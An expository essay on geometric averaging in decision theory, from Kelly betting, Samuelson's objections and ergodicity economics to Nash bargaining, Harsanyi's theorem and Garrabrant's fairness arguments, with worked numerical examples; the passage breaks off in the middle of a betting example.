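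Harwood applies the same gamble to his planet of a million people, who have neither remedy. The wizard offers to keep the population at a million forever, or to toss a coin every generation and make the next one 50 per cent larger or 40 per cent smaller. After 100 generations of the coin, the expected population is about 132 million, but the typical population is about 5,000. After 300 generations, the expected population exceeds 2 trillion, but the typical population is below one, which Harwood reads as extinction. Someone who cares only about expected numbers would choose the coin, although it almost certainly ends in extinction.

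The example is a strong objection to maximizing expected population. Harwood also claims that, over a long period, maximizing the typical growth rate minimizes the risk of extinction. This is not true in general. If someone stakes 20 per cent of her wealth on the 60 per cent bet, her wealth grows faster than if she never bets, but it can also fall below half of what she started with, which could not happen if she never bet.

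### What the growth theorems establish

Kelly showed that, in a game that never ends, a gambler who bets the Kelly fraction will with probability one "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of one who bets any other fixed fraction. He assumed that the bets are independent and that the gambler knows the probabilities, can choose the size of each bet, and reinvests her winnings.

The argument for Kelly betting depends most on reinvestment. Kelly imagined a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. His winnings add up instead of multiplying, so he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. The argument also depends on the gambler knowing the probabilities. If the wire is right 55 per cent of the time and she believes it is right 60 per cent of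 the time, she stakes 20 per cent of her money, which is twice what she should, and typically makes nothing.

The statistician Leo Breiman strengthened the result in 1961. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, summarize his two theorems. With probability one, the ratio of a Kelly bettor's wealth to the wealth of a bettor using any essentially different strategy grows without limit, even if the other bettor varies the stakes. Kelly betting also minimizes the expected time to reach a wealth goal, as the goal becomes very large.

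Harwood states the second theorem for any goal, which is too strong. Suppose the gambler with the 60 per cent wire wants to be 5 per cent richer. One win is enough whether she stakes 20 per cent or 5 per cent, and if she loses, the smaller stake leaves her closer to her goal. She should therefore begin with the smaller stake.

### Samuelson's objection

None of these theorems involves what the money is worth to the gambler. Kelly said he used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because of the value the gambler attached to money. He conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how she values a fortune compared with being broke.

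In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), the economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor is virtually certain to end up richer if the series is long enough. But he denied that her strategy therefore maximizes expected utility, even approximately, for people whose utility is not logarithmic. His counterexample was the utility function x^γ/γ, where x is wealth and γ is any number other than zero.

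An investor with γ = −1 has utility −1/x, so she wants the expected value of 1/x to be as low as possible. Suppose she starts with one unit of wealth and can bet at even odds with a 60 per cent chance of winning. If she makes one bet at the Kelly stake of 0.2, the expected value of 1/x is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, the same as without the bet. Because the bets are independent, the expected value after n Kelly bets is 1ⁿ = 1, so she is indifferent between making a thousand of them and making none.

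Her best stake is about 10.1 per cent, however many bets are to come. Each bet at that stake multiplies the expected value of 1/x by about 0.99, which she values as much as a certain gain of 1 per cent. She values 100 such bets as much as a certain 2.8 times her starting wealth. A Kelly bettor facing the same results has about a 70 per cent chance of being richer than she is after 100 bets, and about a 94 per cent chance after 1,000. The investor can know all this and still keep to her smaller stake, because she gives more weight to bad outcomes than the Kelly bettor does. An investor whose utility is the square root of wealth (γ = ½) would instead stake more than the Kelly bettor, about 38 per cent.

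Samuelson found a partial exception. If utility is bounded above and below, Kelly betting can be the best of the strategies that always stake the same fraction of wealth. However, many nearby fractions do equally well in the limit, and the optimal fraction varies with wealth. It is usually larger than the Kelly fraction when the investor is poor and smaller when she is rich.

Samuelson had attacked the underlying inference earlier, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, where he argued that the probability of a gain is never enough to justify a bet. His example was the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles every time a coin lands tails and the player collects at the first head. The expected prize is infinite. Whatever the price per game, the probability that the player comes out ahead approaches one as he plays more games. If that were enough to justify playing, he should be willing to pay any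 price.

The same paper contains a theorem that a person should not accept a series of bets if she would refuse each of them singly. The theorem applies only if she would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth she might reach during the series, and many cautious people would accept it once they were rich enough. Ross (1999) shows that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common.

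Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly investing but grants that the objections are theoretically correct. He reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an average profit of 14 per cent, which he and Donald Hausch repeated 1,000 times with a starting sum of $1,000:

| | Kelly stake | Half the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
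| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that ended with $1,000 or less | 130 | 46 |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

One unlucky Kelly bettor lost 98 per cent of her money over 700 favourable bets. Many investors therefore use half the Kelly stake or less. Samuelson suggested in letters to Ziemba that half Kelly, or equivalently a utility of −1/x, fits actual behaviour better than the logarithm. The investor who stakes 10.1 per cent has this utility function, and her stake is almost exactly half the Kelly stake.

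Only the argument's claim about wealth survives. Ziemba quotes Harry Markowitz, a founder of modern portfolio theory, who saw no objection to saying that one portfolio does better than another "in the long run" if it is certain to get ahead at some point and stay there. Markowitz added that someone with a finite life and a need to spend money soon may still have good reason to choose the other portfolio. Samuelson, who argued the opposite side, also accepted the point about wealth. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he wrote that the Kelly bettor will probably "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he saw no reason to change those tastes.

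If people choose whatever will probably leave them richer, their preferences can be circular, so this fails as a general rule for defenders of Kelly who reject expected utility. Suppose three lotteries are drawn independently, each with three equally likely prizes. A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Garrabrant instead defends Kelly betting on a single bet as fairness among the bettor's possible selves, a defence that does not depend on long-run growth.

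Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, claim to resolve the dispute by asking which stakes give the best chance of reaching a target return after a finite number of bets. The answers range from Kelly's stakes to taking no risk, and each also maximizes expected utility for a particular power utility function. For the 60 per cent bet, the midpoint is the stake of 10.1 per cent. This result connects the two approaches but favours Samuelson's side, because Kelly's stake becomes one choice among many, and which is best depends on the gambler's attitude to risk.

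### Ergodicity economics

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), Peters tries to do without attitudes to risk by drawing on a distinction from physics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over all possible states equals its average over time in a single system. In the gamble with factors of 1.5 and 0.6, the changes in wealth are not ergodic, because average wealth across all possible players rises while nearly every player's wealth falls. Peters argues that a person should maximize the growth of her wealth over time because she lives through only one sequence of events.

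Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, describe the method as finding a function of wealth whose changes do not depend on current wealth, then maximizing its average change. If each gamble adds or subtracts fixed amounts, the function is wealth itself, so the person should maximize expected wealth. If each gamble multiplies wealth, the function is the logarithm, which gives Kelly's rule. Other processes lie between the two. Expected utility theory permits many utility functions and does not explain why anyone should have a particular one, whereas under this method the way wealth evolves determines the function.

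Peters had already interpreted the history this way in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011). He argued that Bernoulli's logarithmic utility was a growth rate, though Bernoulli did not recognize it. Bernoulli also accepted a square-root function, which does not represent a growth rate for multiplicative gambles. Peters objects that if people can choose any utility function, they can use it to justify reckless behaviour.

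Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied for the economists in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (2020). Harwood cites their paper as a criticism of the claim that ergodicity economics describes how people behave. As a description, the theory implausibly implies that everyone who faces the same kind of gamble should have the same attitude to risk, and that nobody should be cautious about gambles with fixed stakes. The second implication is doubtful even as advice because, according to Harwood, the proof for fixed stakes assumes that wealth can become negative without the person going irreversibly bankrupt.

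The theoretical claim is also weaker than it looks. Expected utility theory does not assume that averages over possible outcomes match averages over time, and its axioms apply even to a choice made only once. Compounding also does not determine which utility function to use. The investor with utility −1/x faces fully multiplicative bets, understands them, and still rejects Kelly's stake. To criticize her, Peters needs the further premise that she ought to care only about the growth rate. In 1971, Samuelson had already called the closely related aim of maximizing the expected average compound return arbitrary.

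People who agree to look at long-run growth can still measure it differently. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing the average logarithmic growth by its standard deviation. Under this criterion, the best stake on the bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning is zero.

Harwood uses Peters's ideas as a guide to what one should do and adds that a gamble need not actually be repeated, because imagining the repetition reveals its general tendency. Harwood leaves it up to us whether to imagine that the stakes stay fixed or grow with past success. Growing stakes are natural for population size, since the size of the next generation depends on the size of the present one. They do not suit lives saved in emergencies, because a rescue service that saves ten people this week does not face ten times as many next week. Over many independent emergencies of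 similar size, the policy with the highest expected number of lives saved almost certainly saves the most. The long-run argument therefore supports maximizing the ordinary expectation here, as it does for the husband with a dollar a week.

### Experiments on growth and betting

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested whether people's attitude to risk changes when gambles multiply their money instead of adding to it or subtracting from it. Each participant came to a laboratory in Copenhagen on two days and received 1,000 kroner (about $155) to gamble with each day. Participants first watched a screen to learn how each of nine images affected their money. On one day the images added or subtracted up to 428 kroner. On the other day they multiplied the current sum by factors from about a half to about two. Participants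 then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, each with an even chance of one of two images. They did not see the results, and at the end of the day the computer applied ten random gambles from those they had chosen to their money.

The analysis covered 18 people. In 25 of the 312 choices, linear and logarithmic utility favour different gambles. Of these, participants made the logarithmic choice 49 per cent of the time on the additive day and 72 per cent on the multiplicative day. Meder and colleagues also estimated risk aversion from all the choices, on a scale where linear utility is 0 and logarithmic utility is 1. The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. A model in which people maximize growth predicted the shift better than a model with the same utility function on both days, and better than prospect theory, which values gains and losses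 separately.

This is good evidence that these participants did not apply one fixed utility function to the money in the game. It is less clear that they were maximizing growth. On the additive day, their choices in the 25 telling cases were close to an even split, although the linear choice was better for growth. The shift also has a simpler explanation. The nine images were equally spaced in kroner on the additive day and on a logarithmic scale on the other. Someone who ranked the images from 1 to 9 and averaged the ranks would appear to have linear utility on the additive day and logarithmic utility on the other, without considering growth. The sample was small, and participants never watched their own choices compound.

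A longer experiment might not make preferences easier to identify. Price and Connaughton simulated agents whose utility functions ranged from linear to nearly logarithmic, and tried to infer each agent's function from its choices in repeated gambles. As the agents grew richer, they began to make the same decisions, so their preferences became harder to tell apart. But the advantage of maximizing growth becomes reliable only over a long series of gambles.

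Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey tested Kelly betting more directly in *Rational Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2016). They gave 61 young people with quantitative training $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin, and told them it would land heads 60 per cent of the time. They capped the payout at $250, which someone who stakes 20 per cent of her money on heads every time typically reaches after about 115 flips. Nearly 30 per cent of the players lost everything. A taste for risk can hardly explain this, because with a cap and plenty of time, even someone who cares only about her average winnings has no reason to stake everything early. The players seem not to have known how to size a bet, which counts against the idea that people maximize growth by instinct.

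### Bet-hedging

Many desert annuals leave some of their seeds dormant even in a year when they could sprout. Suppose good years and droughts are equally likely, a sprouting seed leaves five seeds in a good year and none in a drought, and dormant seeds always survive. If every seed sprouts, the expected number of seeds grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, but the first drought destroys the whole line. If a fraction g sprouts, the line grows by a factor of 1 + 4g in a good year and 1 − g in a drought. The geometric expectation of these factors is highest at g = 0.375, the Kelly stake for an even chance at odds of four to one. At that fraction, the line typically grows by 25 per cent a year.

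Biologists call the strategy bet-hedging. Tal and Tran cite evidence for it in desert annuals and in bacteria that survive antibiotics. But they warn that it is hard to identify in the wild, because differences within a population can have other causes, such as genetic variation. They also point out that the usual models assume endless time and ignore the risk that a small population dies out during a bad run. They instead model two lineages that compete for a fixed number of generations, where each one's payoff is its chance of surviving and outgrowing the other. Kelly's strategy is the unique equilibrium of this game for any number of generations, if the risk of extinction is low.

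That result does not need an infinite future, so it avoids one of Samuelson's complaints. However, it assumes a payoff that depends only on whether one lineage outgrows the other. This suits competition for a shared habitat, but an investor saving for retirement may care how much she has rather than whether her neighbour has more.

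## Nash bargaining as a geometric average over people

People who have to choose together can also use a geometric average. They multiply the amounts each person would gain from an option and pick the option with the largest product. Each factor is now one person's gain instead of the value of one outcome of a gamble, and a natural zero point is what each person gets if the group fails to agree.

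### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950) introduced the rule in *The Bargaining Problem*. He considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. He assumed that they are equally skilled at bargaining, know each other's tastes, and have von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions. Each possible agreement gives them a pair of expected utilities (u₁, u₂), and these pairs make up the feasible set. Because the two people can draw lots between any two agreements, the set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). Nash also assumed that the set is compact (bounded and including its edge), which ensures that a best agreement exists.

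The disagreement point (d₁, d₂) is what they get if they do not cooperate. The Nash product of an agreement is (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), and the Nash bargaining solution is the agreement with the largest product among those that leave neither person worse off than disagreement. For n people with weights pᵢ that add up to 1, the quantity to maximize is

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ.

If pᵢ is the probability of being person i, this is the geometric expectation of one's gain.

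Nash derived the two-person rule from four requirements:

- Pareto optimality: no feasible agreement is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero of someone's utility function does not change which agreement the rule selects, provided the disagreement point changes with it.
- Symmetry: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
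- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the rule did not select does not change the selection.

To show that only his rule meets all four axioms, Nash set the disagreement point to (0, 0) and chose units that put the agreement with the largest product at (1, 1). No feasible pair can then have a sum above 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a pair would raise the product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large symmetric square with one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the whole square were feasible, any rule that meets the axioms would select (1, 1), by symmetry and Pareto optimality. Cutting the square down to the feasible set removes only agreements that such a rule did not select, so it must still select (1, 1).

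### Changing the scale and changing the zero

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack can barter nine goods but have no money. The value of a collection is the sum of the values of the goods in it:

| Good | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
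| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, and Jack gives Bill the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 20 − 8 = 12 and Jack gains 9 − 4 = 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by 100 makes every product 100 times as large, so the same bargain still has the largest product. Someone who maximized the sum would instead give Jack all nine goods. The product's insensitivity to scale is its main attraction, because von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities don't measure whether one person cares more than another.

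Moving the zero does change the bargain. Suppose a neighbour has promised Jack a swap that would leave him 3 better off if his talks with Bill fail. Jack's gain is now measured from 3, so the old bargain, which leaves him 5 better off, has a product of 12 × 2 = 24. The highest product now comes from tossing a coin for the knife and leaving the rest of the deal alone. Bill then gains 9 on average and Jack 6, so the product is 9 × 3 = 27. The neighbour's promise therefore gets Jack an even chance of ending up with the knife.

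Bargaining theorists have disputed the last of the four requirements more than the others. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky 1975) derives a different unique solution from another set of axioms. This solution gives each person the same fraction of the most he could gain without making the other worse off. Bill could gain at most 18 and Jack at most 8.5, so each gets about 62 per cent of his maximum, or 11.2 for Bill and 5.3 for Jack. Nash treats these maximum gains as irrelevant once the parties have ruled them out. His solution also has support that does not depend on his axioms. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) lists several models in which self-interested players reach it by making demands or alternating offers.

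### Garrabrant's construction

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, arrives at the Nash solution without modelling a negotiation. He imagines choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member of the group one is. His utilitarian maximizes "expected expected utility", where the inner expectation covers uncertainty about the world and the outer one uncertainty about who one is. His egalitarian maximizes the expected utility of whoever does worst. Both care about satisfying people's preferences, though Garrabrant agreed with a reader that many philosophers define utilitarianism in terms of welfare instead. Another reader objected that maximizing the worst case is John Rawls's decision rule and a controversial definition of egalitarianism.

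The utilitarian needs a scale for each person's utility and a probability of being that person, while the egalitarian needs a scale and a zero point for each person. Both rules give bad results when the scales are badly chosen. If Cookie Monster gets an enormous number of units of utility from every cookie, the utilitarian spends nearly everything on cookies. If even the best possible world gives Oscar the Grouch only a tiny fraction of a unit, the egalitarian spends nearly everything on Oscar.

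Garrabrant thinks we have some grip on the probabilities and the zero points but almost none on the scales. His theorem takes the probabilities and zero points as given. It assumes that the group may randomize and that some option gives everyone a positive utility. There is then a choice of scales at which the utilitarian and the egalitarian recommend the same option, and that option is the Nash solution. The proof runs as follows, with pᵢ as the probability of being person i:

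1. Start with any scales and let A be the option that maximizes p₁ ln u₁ + … + pₙ ln uₙ. This is the logarithm of the weighted Nash product, so A is the Nash solution.
2. Multiplying someone's utility by a constant only adds a constant to this total, so A stays on top whatever the scales.
3. Rescale so that everyone gets exactly 1 from A.
4. Suppose some option B had a higher weighted sum, 1 + ε. A lottery with a small chance t of B, and A otherwise, gives person i a utility of 1 + t(uᵢ(B) − 1). Near 1, the logarithm of a number rises at the same rate as the number itself, so the total in step 1 initially rises at the rate p₁(u₁(B) − 1) + … + pₙ(uₙ(B) − 1) = ε. But A already maximizes that total, so B cannot exist, and A maximizes the weighted sum.
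5. An option that gave everyone more than 1 would have a weighted sum above 1, which step 4 has ruled out. So A also maximizes the minimum.

For Bill and Jack with equal weights, one new unit equals 12 of Bill's old units or 5 of Jack's. The ball is then worth 0.17 to Bill and 0.20 to Jack, and the knife is worth 0.50 to Bill and 0.40 to Jack. Giving each of the nine goods to whoever values it more on the new scales reproduces the Nash bargain.

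The solution is only guaranteed to be unique if everyone must also end up with the same utility. Garrabrant first claimed that it was almost unique without this condition, then corrected himself when a reader asked for the proof. His counterexample has three equally likely people, A, B and C, whose utilities satisfy a ≤ 1 and b² + c² ≤ 1. If A's scale is tiny, A is nearly always the worst off, so any option that gives A his maximum also maximizes the minimum. The scales for B and C can then make almost any split between them maximize the sum. With the equal-utility condition, the common utility can be scaled to 1. Since the equal option maximizes the weighted sum, no feasible option has a weighted sum above 1. The expected logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the expectation, so no option has an expected logarithm above ln 1 = 0. The equal option reaches 0, so it is the Nash solution,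 which is unique in the utilities it gives.

The equal-weights result is older than Garrabrant's post. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, credits it to Harsanyi in 1959 and Lloyd Shapley in 1969, and Nash's proof already includes the rescaling to (1, 1). For unequal weights, Rachmilevitch's egalitarian rule gives people gains in proportion to their weights, whereas Garrabrant's ignores the weights. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, Rachmilevitch's weighted egalitarian and weighted utilitarian rules meet at a Nash solution with exponents of 4/5 and 1/5.

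The agreement between the sum and the minimum is a weaker argument for the product than it appears, because the scales come from the solution and so cannot independently confirm that it is fair. They count each person's gain as 1, even if one person's life depends on the outcome and the other hardly cares. Someone who thinks people's gains are comparable will object that this discards the most important information. Garrabrant answers that one might still want the Nash solution "for the sake of fairness", which is a moral reason that the theorem doesn't supply.

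### Does the product lean towards the sum?

If utilities are comparable, one can ask how the Nash solution compares with the two rules that it reconciles. Rachmilevitch shows that, for two people, it always lies on the edge of the feasible set between the agreement with the largest sum and the agreement with equal gains. Taking Bill's and Jack's numbers at face value:

| Rule | Bill's gain | Jack's gain |
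|---|---|---|
| Largest sum, with Bill keeping the ball | 14 | 4 |
| Nash solution | 12 | 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| Largest minimum | 6.75 | 6.75 |

Rachmilevitch argues that this compromise favours the sum. If only one agreement maximizes the sum, the Nash solution selects it whenever the Nash solution gives equal gains. But the Nash solution can also maximize the sum without giving equal gains. If the best agreements are (1, 0.7), (0.75, 0.75) and lotteries between them, (1, 0.7) has the largest product and the largest sum, but (0.75, 0.75) has the largest minimum. This can happen only when the feasible set has a corner. If its edge is smooth and curved, the Nash solution maximizes the sum exactly when it gives equal gains. When each person's largest possible gain is 1, the Nash solution lies between the agreement with the largest sum and the agreement that maximizes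 the average of the sum and the minimum.

That result depends on the common scale. Suppose one person can gain at most 1, the other can gain at most 3, and the efficient agreements form a straight line between those extremes. Maximizing either the sum or the average then gives everything to the second person, while the Nash solution gives each person half of their maximum. Rachmilevitch points out that adding utilities has no moral meaning unless they are comparable. People who adopt the Nash solution because they doubt such comparisons therefore can't say that it leans either way. The proofs also cover only two people.

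### Harsanyi's theorem and the premise a product must reject

The main argument for summing utilities across people is the theorem that Broome used to defend Bernoulli's Hypothesis. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived it from two premises. The first is that personal and overall good both satisfy expected utility theory. The second, ex ante Pareto, is that a lottery is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone, and that two lotteries are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone, judged by people's prospects before the uncertainty resolves. Together, these premises imply that each person has a positive weight and that the better lottery is the one with the higher weighted sum of expected utilities.

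Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. An apple has utility a for Ann, and a strawberry has utility s for Bob. Let V be the moral value of an outcome, with V = 0 if both get coconuts, and compare two coin tosses:

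- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so ex ante Pareto makes the tosses equally good. Since V obeys expected utility, ½V(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry). Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving both people their fruit is the sum of the values of giving it to each person alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, ex ante Pareto makes V proportional to her utility, so V(apple, coconut) = wa for some weight w. By the same reasoning for Bob, V(coconut, strawberry) = vs for some weight v. Adding the two gives V(apple, strawberry) = wa + vs.

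The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi thought they could be objective or rest on value judgements, depending on how much one knows about the people concerned. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount Amartya Sen's complaint that the theorem has little relevance to social ethics. His complaint depends on the disputed link between these utilities and wellbeing.

A rule that multiplies utilities is incompatible with one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose one outcome gives Ann a utility of 4 and Bob a utility of 1, and another gives Ann 1 and Bob 4. Garrabrant's rule multiplies their expected utilities, so each outcome scores 4. A fair coin toss between the outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 2.5, so it scores 6.25. The rule respects ex ante Pareto but violates independence, because it ranks the toss above both of its possible results. Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's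 use of the independence axiom in 1967.

Someone who wants to keep independence could instead multiply the utilities in each outcome and then take the expectation. This rule differs from the Nash solution and violates ex ante Pareto. It values an even chance of (4, 4) or (1, 1) at (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5 and an even chance of (4, 1) or (1, 4) at 4, although Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the two lotteries. Some philosophers reject ex ante Pareto anyway, because they think only the final distribution matters.

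### Weights that make any efficient agreement best

The product handles simple division better than the sum. Suppose Ann and Bob are splitting £100 and each values money linearly. Maximizing a weighted sum gives all the money to whoever gains more weighted utility per pound, and if they gain equally, all splits score the same. Maximizing a weighted product divides the money in proportion to the weights, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Ann £60 and Bob £40.

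The geometric utilitarian theorem generalizes this. It assumes a finite number of people, a convex and compact feasible set, and zero points that make every utility zero or more. For every Pareto-optimal point z = (z₁, …, zₙ), there are then weights for which z maximizes the weighted product. The first step is to find weights w₁ to wₙ for which z maximizes the weighted sum, which the convexity of the set guarantees. If that sum is above zero, the weights for the product are

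qᵢ = wᵢzᵢ ÷ (w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ).

When every zᵢ is positive, we can check this by comparing z with any other feasible point u. The weighted product at u divided by the weighted product at z is the geometric expectation of the ratios uᵢ/zᵢ with probabilities qᵢ, which cannot exceed their ordinary expectation. That ordinary expectation is the weighted sum at u divided by the weighted sum at z, which is at most 1. So no feasible point has a larger weighted product than z.

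In Bill and Jack's case, any weight for Bill between about 0.44 and 0.55 selects the Nash bargain, and any weight between about 0.64 and 0.78 selects the bargain in which he keeps the ball. If every weight qᵢ is positive, z is the only maximum. If someone's weight is zero, other points may tie with z, including wasteful ones. For example, if Bob has no weight, giving him £100 ties with giving him nothing, even when the £100 takes nothing from Ann.

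The theorem gives little reason to prefer products to sums, since any Pareto-optimal point also maximizes a sum with suitable weights. It also lets one describe even a very lopsided bargain as maximizing a product. A group can use the weighted product to choose an outcome only if it fixes the weights and zero points before it knows which outcome they will select. If the fixed weights are positive, the product always has a single maximum, while a whole range of compromises may tie under the sum.

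### Disagreement points and threats

The zero point is harder to fix than the weights. The problem is especially clear in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's work, where the bargainers are moral theories between which one person is undecided, because nothing would literally happen if the theories failed to agree. They consider setting the zero at each party's worst available result, at the result of letting a randomly chosen party decide, or at some outside baseline such as doing nothing. If there are only two options and each party prefers a different one, the first zero leads to a lottery that gives each party's favourite a chance equal to that party's weight, while other zeros can favour one option outright.

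When talks between real people fail, the outcome can depend on force. Esteban and Sakovics describe the disagreement point as the outcome of a presumably wasteful interaction that follows a breakdown, so different kinds of conflict lead to different bargains. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cases where threats play a role. Suppose Jack can threaten to burn down Bill's shed, which would lower Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 1. If gains are measured from the outcome where the shed burns, the original bargain has a product of 24 × 6 = 144, and tossing a coin for the knife has a product of 21 × 7 = 147. The coin toss now has the higher product, so Jack gets a half chance of the knife without carrying out his threat.

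This may be an accurate prediction, but it is a poor account of fairness. Garrabrant suggests that the zero should be an achievable default world, perhaps one defined by people's boundaries. If nobody burns sheds in that world, Jack's threat gains him nothing. This seems right, but it requires a view about what people may do to one another before their utilities can be multiplied, and much of the moral disagreement will be about that view.

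Even a peaceful alternative to a deal need not change the zero point from which gains are measured. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) discusses an argument by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, who distinguish what people get during an impasse from what they could get by abandoning the talks. A person's threat to leave is credible only if leaving is better for the person than the deal. On this view, the neighbour's offer of 3 should not help Jack, because he was getting 5 anyway. It would matter only if it were worth more than 5. The three also supported this treatment with experiments.

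### Groups with factions

With three or more people, some of them may be able to make a deal without the rest. Ray and Vohra derive a rule for this case from modified versions of Nash's axioms. A coalition blocks an agreement if it can offer every one of its members more, and the solution maximizes the product of gains among unblocked agreements. Coalitions' options restrict which agreements can be chosen, but each person's gain is still measured from the disagreement point.

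Suppose three people can share £12 if they all agree, and value money linearly. The Nash solution gives each of them £4. If Ann and Bob could get £6 without Cat, they would have only £3 each, so the solution wouldn't change. If they could get £9, they would have £4.50 each and would block the equal split. Giving one of them £4.50 is enough to prevent this, so the solution gives either Ann or Bob £4.50 and the other two people £3.75 each. Ann and Bob's shared threat therefore leaves one of them worse off than under the equal split, and the rule doesn't determine which. Ray and Vohra allow for several solutions and have only partial results on when there is just one. So maximizing the product no longer guarantees a single compromise, which was one of its advantages over maximizing the sum.

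If two of three equally weighted people have identical preferences, their exponents add, and the pair counts as one person with a weight of two thirds. People therefore can't change the result by redrawing the line between factions, but a faction's influence grows with its size. A committee that wants two parties of unequal size to have equal influence has to give their members unequal weights.

### Side payments

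Nash pointed out that money changes the problem. Suppose Bill's and Jack's numbers are values in pounds, and both have cash to spare. Under the barter bargain, Jack holds a ball that is worth £1 to him and £2 to Bill. Both would gain if Jack sold it back for £1.50, so the bargain was efficient only while they had no money. With payments, they should choose which goods to trade by maximizing the sum of their gains, which comes to £18, and use the product only to divide that sum. Payments let them divide it in any way, and the product is largest when each gains £9.

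The forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* extends this with an example of 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for one cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Without payments, the Nash solution gives each of them 50 tokens, so Bob forgoes $500 million for Alice to get 50 cents. With payments, Bob takes all the tokens and gives Alice $500 million. A reader objected that an equal split places no value on Bob's ability to get a better price. The reply was that nobody gets anything unless both agree, so both are equally necessary to the surplus, although any costs Bob had paid to acquire his ability should be subtracted before the split. Another reader thought that a rational Alice could not demand more than $1, the most she could get by exchanging the tokens herself.

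The dispute is only about how to divide the money, since both sides can accept that Bob should have the tokens. This is a strong case for maximizing the sum wherever people can pay compensation and actually do. But it depends on each person valuing an extra dollar about equally however much they already have, and on their having enough money to pay. The post's author grants that auction bids show how much people value something only if they can afford to bid that much. A poor patient may need a treatment more than a rich one but bid less for it, and a rule that maximizes the sum of bids would then give it to the rich one.

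## Giving each hypothesis and each desire a share of the decision

Garrabrant defends Kelly betting as fair to a bettor's possible selves, an argument that applies even to someone who will bet only once. He treats these selves as members of a group. Each owns a share of the bettor's money in proportion to that self's probability, and they bargain over how to use it.

### One bet and two possible selves

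Suppose Helen has $100 and thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Someone offers her even odds on either side, for any sum. One of her possible selves will see heads and the other will see tails. A dollar that goes to her heads-self adds 1.5 times as much to her expected wealth as a dollar that goes to her tails-self. To maximize expected wealth, she should therefore bet all $100 on heads, which would leave her tails-self with nothing.

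Garrabrant suggests thinking of the tails-self as the rightful owner of 40 per cent of the money, which Helen would seize by betting everything on heads. If each self controls its own share, the heads-self bets $60 on heads and the tails-self bets $40 on tails. As with Kelly's gambler who backs both teams, the bets partly cancel and leave a net bet of $20 on heads, which is the Kelly stake. Helen ends up with $120 if the coin lands heads and $80 if it lands tails.

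This simple division works only if Helen can take either side at fair odds. If a winning bet pays 95 cents per dollar, the two separate bets leave the heads-self with $117 and the tails-self with $78, and Helen loses money on bets that cancel each other. Garrabrant therefore has the selves reach a Nash bargain. Each values money linearly, the zero point is having no money, and the weights are the probabilities. They choose the stake s on heads that maximizes

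(100 + 0.95s)^0.6 × (100 − s)^0.4.

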